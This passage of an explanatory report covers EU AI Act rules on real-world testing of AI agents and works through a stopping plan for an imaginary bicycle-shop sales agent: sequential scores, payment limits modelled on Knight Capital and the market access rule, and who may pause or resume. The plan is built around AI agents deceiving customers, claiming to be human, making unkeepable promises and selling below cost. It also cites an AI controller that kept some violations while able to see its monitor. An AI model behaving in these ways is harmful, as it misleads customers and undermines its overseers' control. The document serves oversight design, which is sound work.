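Many small harms may have to be reported if they cross borders. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), companies must report "widespread infringements" by high-risk systems as well as serious incidents. One form of widespread infringement occurs when the same unlawful practice by the same operator harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at once. A chain whose agent misled customers in France, Italy and Spain might therefore have to report it, but a chain with 50 shops in France alone would not meet the three-country requirement. However, the provision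 on mitigating or suspending a test mentions only serious incidents.

### Hiring mechanics and selling snacks

Whether these rules apply to the Lyon shop depends on what its agent is for. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include employment, worker management and access to self-employment, as WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) explains. The Act also covers AI in certain regulated products, but a bicycle shop's agent is not one of those.

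| Task | On the list of high-risk uses? |
|---|---|
| Selling snacks and helmets | No |
| Answering customers' questions about repairs | No |
| Screening and interviewing applicants | Yes |
| Drawing up rotas and issuing warnings | Probably, as worker management |
| Choosing a freelance mechanic | Possibly, as access to self-employment |

An agent that only sold snacks would fall outside the testing rules, even if it lied to customers. It might still break consumer law, but the start-up would not need an approved plan, and no authority could suspend the experiment under Article 76. Luna's work in San Francisco also included hiring, so the testing rules would probably cover a similar shop in Lyon.

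If one agent does all five tasks, the rules probably apply to the whole agent, because the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, not message by message. The customer with the bad frame would then be protected by rules written mainly for job applicants. The start-up could avoid this by building separate agents for staff and customers, and only the staff agent would need an approved plan. Separating them makes sense anyway, because an agent that sells helmets doesn't need to see personnel files, but it would leave customers less protected.

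Listed systems are also exempt if they pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. An agent that only reminds staff of a rota a manager drew up might qualify. The start-up would have to document its reasons, and authorities could ask to see them.

Calling the shop a research project would not necessarily exempt it from the Act. According to the text in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but this exemption does not cover real-world testing. A separate exemption covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that built its own hiring agent for one study might be able to use this exemption, but a start-up that hopes to sell its agent could not.

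The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, partly to check whether it complies with the Act. An experiment meant to observe misbehaviour, such as putting an agent in a shop just to see what goes wrong, may not meet that definition. Whether it would then count as exempt research or as an ordinary launch is debatable, and the two carry different duties. An organisation planning such an experiment in Europe should settle this with the authority beforehand.

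### What applies in December 2026

The EU originally planned to apply the testing rules and the main duties for high-risk systems on the same day, 2 August 2026. In July 2026 it postponed the duties, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Testing, consent, incident reporting and the authorities' powers over tests (Articles 60, 61, 73 and 76) | 2 August 2026 |
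| Classification and main duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

This leaves a gap of 16 months in which the Act regulates tests of a hiring agent more strictly than its use. If the start-up calls its project in Lyon a test, it needs an approved plan, informed consent and a way to reverse the agent's decisions. If it puts the agent on the market in December 2026 instead, the main high-risk duties do not yet apply, though employment and data protection law do. A careful company therefore has a legal reason to skip the test, which legislators are unlikely to have intended.

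Article 60 covers "high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III". The most natural reading is that the list itself is enough to identify these systems, since the amending law kept the original start date for the testing rules and extended them to more products. But a lawyer could argue that Article 60 has nothing to regulate yet, because the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a company ordered to suspend its test could use that argument to challenge the order.

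The delay may also have a lasting effect, because high-risk systems already on the market before the new date come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could stay exempt until its design changed significantly. That may not take very long, because developers often switch their agents to newer models, and such a switch could well count as a significant change.

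## A worked stopping plan for an agent that deals with the public

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident would not cover most of the false statements and broken promises likely from an agent in a shop, so a team that wants to protect its customers from them has to write its own stopping rule. Suppose the bicycle shop lets an agent sell helmets, lights and repairs online for ten weeks. The agent has about 20 conversations an hour, day and night, each with a different person, or about 33,600 in all. The shop and its plan are imaginary. The numbers illustrate how to set thresholds, and a real team would have to choose its own.

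### Three levels of event

The plan sorts events by what happened to other people, whatever reasons the agent gives for its actions.

| Level | What it covers | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | A slip that someone corrects before anyone relies on it | The agent quotes the wrong helmet size and corrects it before the customer orders | Keep a record |
| Counted | A material falsehood, or a promise the shop cannot keep | The agent guarantees a repair by Friday although the mechanic is away | Tell the customer the truth and add the event to the count |
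| Immediate pause | An uncompensated loss to a third party, persistent deception about identity, or a likely crime | The agent sends a cycling club's deposit to a fraudster | Pause the agent |

A falsehood is material if the truth could have changed what the customer did. A loss is uncompensated if the shop has not repaid it by the time staff find out. If the agent charges a customer twice but the payment system refunds her a minute later, staff count the event and let the agent continue. Deception about identity is persistent if the agent repeats its claim to be human after someone questions it, or invents a person to vouch for the shop. A reasonable suspicion is enough to treat a crime as likely, so staff pause the agent before they ask a lawyer.

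Some events will be hard to classify. Two people should classify each one separately, and if they disagree, the higher level applies. Otherwise a team that wants the run to continue could gradually reclassify its counted events as slips.

The log must record when the agent sent a message, when the customer acted on it and when someone corrected it, to show whether the correction came in time. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a company can learn from its old logs about a proposed change to an agent. When the logs did not record the step at which harm occurred, the researchers could not tell whether stopping the agent would have prevented it, and the highest level of harm they could not rule out rose by as much as 2.5 times.

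One event is enough for an immediate pause because the harm is serious or hard to undo, as in the European rules for first drug trials. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes a similar division for an agent's decisions before it acts. The agent may correct ordinary mistakes itself, but it must hand over to a person if an action is prohibited, irreversible or not clearly allowed. The shop can apply this to refunds above $100, for example, to prevent some of the events in the bottom row.

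### A running score for counted events

Counted events need a different rule, because any agent that talks to 480 people a day will sometimes mislead one. Suppose the shop can accept counted events in 1% of conversations, if staff correct each one, and considers 5% unacceptable. At the acceptable rate, the agent would still mislead about five customers a day and 336 over ten weeks, so the shop should not call that rate harmless.

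The shop keeps a score that starts at 1 and measures how much better the unacceptable rate explains the record than the acceptable rate does. A counted event is five times as likely at 5% as at 1%, so each one multiplies the score by 5. A clean conversation has a 95% chance at the unacceptable rate and a 99% chance at the acceptable rate, so each one multiplies the score by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. After *k* counted events in *n* conversations, the score is

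5^*k* × (0.95/0.99)^(*n* − *k*).

The shop pauses the agent when the score reaches 20. One event can raise it no higher than 5. A second event brings it to 25 if there have been no clean conversations, to 20.3 if there have been five, and to 19.5 if there have been six. Two events therefore cause a pause only if they fall within the first seven conversations. The same calculation gives the limits for later events:

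| Counted event | Causes a pause if it occurs within the first |
|---|---:|
| Second | 7 conversations |
| Third | 47 conversations |
| Fourth | 87 conversations |
| Fifth | 127 conversations |

Each further event extends the limit by about 40 conversations. Staff can print the table so that nobody needs to calculate the score by hand.

If the agent misleads 5% of its customers from the start, the score takes about 88 conversations on average to reach 20. At 20 conversations an hour, that is nearly four and a half hours, during which the agent misleads four or five people. The rule is weaker against rates between the shop's two chosen rates. On average the score rises only if counted events occur in more than about 2.5% of conversations, so an agent that misleads 2% of customers is more likely than not to avoid being paused. A shop that finds 2% intolerable should lower its unacceptable rate,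 though the score will then need more conversations to distinguish that rate from 1%.

### Why the false alarm chance is at most 5%

If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.

The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game. If 1,000 gamblers each start with $1, they still have $1,000 between them on average, however long they play. If they cannot go into debt and each leaves on reaching $20, then on average no more than 50 of them, or 5%, can leave with $20.

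This is Ville's inequality. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) states the general form, in which the probability that such a score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The shop can therefore check its score after every conversation without raising the 5% limit, whereas the boundaries that drug trials use are designed mainly for a few planned reviews. Lindon, a statistician at Netflix, makes the same argument for software updates. Companies often try an update on a small random group of devices first and withdraw it if performance falls, and continuous checking lets them withdraw a bad update sooner.

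The true chance of a false alarm is lower, about 3%, because the score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing exactly on it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to use this slack. A team that fixes the end of its monitoring in advance can lower the threshold and catch a bad agent sooner, but it may lose the guarantee if it keeps monitoring past that date.

Researchers have begun to apply such scores to language models. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one that uses the same threshold of 1/α and raises an alarm when a model's attempt at a task seems to be failing. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes one for agents, whose alarm can stop the agent, hand the case to a person or make the agent look up its information again.

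### Lies that come in clusters

Ville's inequality does not require conversations to be independent. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) sets out the general theory without that assumption. But the 5% limit holds only if the chance of a counted event, given everything that has happened before, is at most 1% in every conversation, not just on average.

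Suppose a wrong entry gets into the agent's notes about once in 500 conversations, and each time the agent misleads five customers in a row before the entry disappears. On average, the agent misleads 1% of customers. But five misled customers in a row will take the score past 20 if the run begins within the first 123 conversations, which has about a 22% chance of happening. Staff would want to stop such a run anyway, but correcting the one entry may solve the problem.

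Errors are likely to come in clusters. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more errors when their own earlier errors were in their context. Asking them to check their work did not fully solve this, but showing them only the most recent steps helped. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the effect disappears when models reason at length before answering, so it may be smaller in newer systems. Such reasoning may not help an agent whose notes contain a false delivery date, because the agent may have no reason to doubt the date.

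A long run of good conversations at the start causes the opposite problem. After 1,000 clean conversations, the score is close to zero. If the agent then began misleading 5% of customers, the score would take more than 1,000 further conversations to reach 20, and the agent would mislead over 50 customers in that time. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats detecting such a change quickly, without too many false alarms, as a separate statistical problem.

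The shop deals with this by resetting the score to 1 every morning. The 5% limit then applies to each day, not to the whole run. A separate rule pauses the agent after four counted events in one hour, which catches a burst in the afternoon, when the score may already be low. If counted events occurred independently in 1% of conversations, this rule would have about a 7% chance of a false alarm in ten weeks.

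### Errors that nobody notices

The score counts only the falsehoods that someone finds. If reviewers miss half, an agent that misleads 5% of customers appears to mislead 2.5%. At that rate the score has almost no tendency to rise, so a pause that should have come within hours could take a very long time.

The shop can fix this by measuring how much the reviewers miss and adjusting the rule. Staff can slip some conversations with known falsehoods into the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch half, the shop should compare recorded rates of 0.5% and 2.5%. A counted event still multiplies the score by 5, but a clean conversation now multiplies it by 0.975/0.995, or about 0.98. A second event now causes a pause if it comes within the first 12 conversations instead of the first 7, and a third if it comes within the first 93 instead of the first 47. The adjusted rule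 works again, but it takes about twice as many conversations to catch a bad agent.

Reviewers can also mark true statements as false. That pushes the recorded rate of a good agent above 1%, and the limit on false alarms no longer holds. To reduce both kinds of mistake, reviewers need the order book and the mechanic's calendar.

### Promises as debts

A limit on cash will not protect customers, as the $1 Cybertruck sale showed. Suppose the agent holds $1,000 and has promised goods that will cost $1,400 to supply. It is $400 short, but its balance looks healthy and would look healthier with each new customer's payment.

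The plan therefore uses free funds, which are the cash minus the cost of keeping every promise the agent has made. If refunding a customer would cost more than supplying the goods, the refund is subtracted instead. Software outside the agent calculates free funds before confirming each order and rejects any order that would take them below $0. In the example, it would have rejected the order that took the total promised above $1,000.

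The software can count only promises entered in an order form, so the agent should quote prices, delivery dates and refunds there, not in free text. Customers will still rely on a promise such as "we'll have it ready by Friday" in an ordinary message, so staff record any promise made outside the form as a counted event and add its cost to the debts.

### Knight Capital and automatic limits

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million after a fault in its trading software ran for about 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Old code on that server no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept trading and produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

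Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the trading. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it neither sent alerts nor displayed the limits. By the end, the positions totaled about $6.65 billion. They had grown by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, too fast for a person watching the screen to enforce a $2 million limit. Some of Knight's other limits did not count orders that it had sent but not yet completed, just as a limit on cash spent does not count promises.

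The staff also did not know when to disconnect the system, because Knight had no written procedure for it. They tried to repair it while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to those servers too. With a written instruction to pause first and look for the cause afterwards, Knight would have lost some business but might have saved a great deal of money.

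A US regulation, Rule 15c3-5 or the market access rule, already called for better controls. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to set credit or capital limits in advance and reject orders that would exceed them. In the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the SEC explains that brokers must measure exposure by the orders they enter, not the trades they complete, because losses can build up very quickly. The checks must be automatic and run before an order reaches the market. The rule did not prevent Knight's losses; a written limit works only after someone connects it to the system and tests it. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

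Brokers objected that many orders are never completed, so counting them all in full exaggerates the risk. The SEC let them discount orders not yet completed if they keep checking that their estimates are accurate. The shop could do the same with quotes that customers have not yet accepted. If one in ten customers normally accepts, ten quotes that would each cost the shop $100 might count as a debt of $100 instead of $1,000. But if the agent suddenly offers everything for $1, nearly everyone will accept, so the shop should use the reduced count only for quotes at ordinary prices.

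The shop adopts three automatic limits based on the market access rule:

- The software rejects any order that would take free funds below $0, and warns staff when they fall below $200.
- It holds any sale below cost until a person approves it, which would have stopped the $5 MacBooks.
- It pauses all sales if refunds, compensation and sales below cost add up to $300 in a week.

The $300 limit catches a series of small losses that the other two would let through. The shop should also keep customers' deposits in an account that the agent cannot make payments from.

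### Exposure before anyone notices

The number of people an agent can reach before someone discovers a fault is

exposure = contacts per hour × detection delay in hours.

At 20 contacts an hour, a fault that goes unnoticed for three days exposes 1,440 people (20 × 72 hours), while one that staff discover within an hour exposes 20. At an error rate of 5%, the agent would mislead an average of 72 people in the first case and one in the second. The time staff take to respond after discovering the fault adds to these figures.

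The formula is most useful for working back from a limit on how many people a mistake can reach. Suppose the shop's staff can telephone 40 people in a day to put a mistake right, and never want to expose more than that. If they check conversations every hour, the agent could handle 40 an hour. If nobody checks for eight hours at night, it should handle no more than five an hour until morning. The shop can meet the limit by slowing the agent down, checking more often or closing at night. Slowing the agent is usually easiest, since it means changing only one setting.

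The score can rise only after someone has classified a conversation, so reading the day's conversations each evening would delay a rule that should react in about four hours until the next day. In the plan, a second language model therefore checks each conversation against the shop's records within the hour, and staff confirm what it flags. The payment limits apply before a transaction goes through, so their detection delay is close to zero.

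### Who may pause and who may resume

| Who | May pause the agent? | May resume? | May change a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic cut-offs | Yes, at the set thresholds | No | No |
| Any member of staff | Yes, for any reason | No | Only to make it stricter |
| Independent board | Yes | Yes | Yes, in writing |
| The agent | Yes, by handing over to a person | No | No |

Pausing should be easy because a mistaken pause does little harm. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares stopping an AI agent with stopping an escalator, which anyone present may do by pressing a button. It describes two ways this can fail. Someone might press the button without cause, and the sudden stop can injure riders, or nobody might press it when they should. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than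 twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later.

If everyone is allowed to pause the agent, each person may wait for someone else to do it. The shop therefore makes one staff member on each shift responsible for pausing the agent when in doubt, and nobody has to justify a pause that turns out to be unnecessary. A pause immediately blocks the agent's messages and payments. The person on duty takes over open orders, which avoids most of the harm a sudden stop could do to customers.

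The switch also has to work. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. In cases where a stop was possible but did not happen, agentic systems mostly lacked a technical means of stopping them, while systems that caused economic or informational harm mostly lacked someone with the authority to stop them. Staff should test the switch before the shop opens and weekly after that, and confirm that it stops every copy of the agent and every account the agent uses.

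Only the board may resume the run, and the agent stays off if no member replies. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) builds a similar rule into software, keeping a suspended agent suspended until a higher authority responds. The shop's board has three members from outside the business. One on-call member can lift a pause triggered by the score, but two must agree after an immediate-pause event. They apply conditions for resuming that were written before the run. AISI's August report lacked such conditions.

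The same division applies to the limits. Under the market access rule, brokers must keep direct control of the risk limits on their customers' trading, because a customer in charge of its own limits "would be policing itself". The same would be true of an agent that could change its own threshold. Staff might also raise a limit on a busy afternoon and forget to lower it again. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US broker regulator FINRA, reports that some firms change their limits during the day without approval or a written reason and fail to ensure that temporary changes expire. At the shop, any increase needs the board's approval and lapses at midnight.

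### Proposals to fix the rules beforehand

Several works from 2026 recommend writing down parts of such a plan before an agent starts. For agents that modify their own instructions or tools, Lonkar (2026) recommends in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that each modified version first run on a limited scale, with "an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop". The organisation should decide beforehand, based on the risk, who can restore the earlier version. Lonkar also warns that restoring it does not undo what the agent has already done to other people. The proposal is mainly statistical, and Lonkar tested it only in a simulation without a real agent.

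Before companies examine the evidence, Zhao and colleagues want them to declare a proposed change, the rule for approving it, and the value they will assign to an interrupted task. The shop would therefore decide in advance how to count a sale that a pause cuts short. Otherwise, staff could record it as either a harm prevented or a customer let down, depending on how they wanted the plan to look.

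*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that whoever delegates a task state its purpose, its limits, the values that should guide the agent when no rule applies, and the conditions for handing control back. Those conditions can include uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes or signs that the agent is drifting from its task. The agent has to recognise most of these itself, so they can only supplement thresholds that someone else checks.

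*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for publicly registering a study before it begins. The template covers the exact model and prompts, and for studies in stages it requires the rules for moving from one stage to the next. It is meant to keep researchers from trying many versions and reporting the one that worked, not to prevent agents from harming people, but it could also hold a stopping plan. The public date would prove that the thresholds were set before the events. Researchers may depart from their plan if they disclose and justify the change, so a shop could make a limit stricter in its third week.

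These are all proposals, and they go further than current law. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other instruments on AI governance and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies when a system may restart.

The monitor's rule and score should stay private during the run. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) found that when an AI controller could see both, monitoring still reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

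### Scaling the plan to the stakes

The plan costs money. Reading all 480 conversations a day at two minutes each would take people 16 hours. If a language model reads them all and people check the 40 most doubtful ones and a random 30, the checking takes a little over two hours. The board's members also have to be available. Spending on supervision should depend on the number of people the agent contacts and what they could lose, not on the price of the model. A team might reasonably question so much supervision for an experiment that costs very little to run, but the low cost also allows the agent to contact 33,600 people. Vaccaro answers a similar objection to registering cheap studies by pointing out that low cost allows researchers to run so many versions.

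Alarm fatigue is a more serious problem, because people who receive too many warnings stop reading them. On the morning of Knight's loss, its systems sent staff 97 emails about the faulty code before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them. An alarm that automatically pauses the agent works even if nobody reads it, but it must go off rarely enough that staff leave it on.

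The choice of statistical test greatly affects the rate of false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined tests for whether an automated judge of language models has itself changed over time. When nothing had changed, a common rolling test raised a false alarm in 75% of cases on one dataset and 67% on another, while a score like the shop's did so in 3%.

With a daily false alarm chance of about 3%, the shop can expect two false alarms from its score in ten weeks. It could raise the threshold from 20 to 1,400, which limits the chance of any false alarm in the whole run to 5%. But an agent that misleads 5% of customers would then handle about 190 conversations before the alarm, instead of 88, and mislead about five more people. Two needless pauses of a few hours each seem preferable to that.

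For an agent that sells stickers, the full plan would be excessive. A simple way to scale it is to multiply the exposure by the most that each person could lose:

| Agent | People exposed before detection | Most each could lose | Total at risk | Suitable plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Sticker seller: 2 contacts an hour, checked daily | 48 | $3 | $144 | A spending cap, an evening look at the log, and one outsider who approves a restart |
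| Bicycle shop: 20 contacts an hour, checked hourly | 20 | $60 | $1,200 | The full plan |
| Agent taking deposits for building work: 2 contacts an hour, checked hourly | 2 | $5,000 | $10,000 | The full plan, and a person approves every promise and payment first |

The builder's agent reaches the fewest people but needs the strictest plan. Its acceptable and unacceptable rates should also be lower, perhaps 0.1% and 1%. Each counted event would then multiply the score by 10, and a second event within 179 conversations would cause a pause. The totals at risk in the table also depend on regular checks. If the bicycle shop's staff stopped checking for three days, the shop's total would rise from $1,200 to $86,400.

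Money is only a rough measure of harm, so the total should also include an estimate of the time strangers lose to unwanted emails. The events that cause an immediate pause should be the same at every scale. An agent that keeps insisting it is human deceives the buyer of a $3 sticker as much as the buyer of a new roof, and pausing a sticker shop costs almost nothing.
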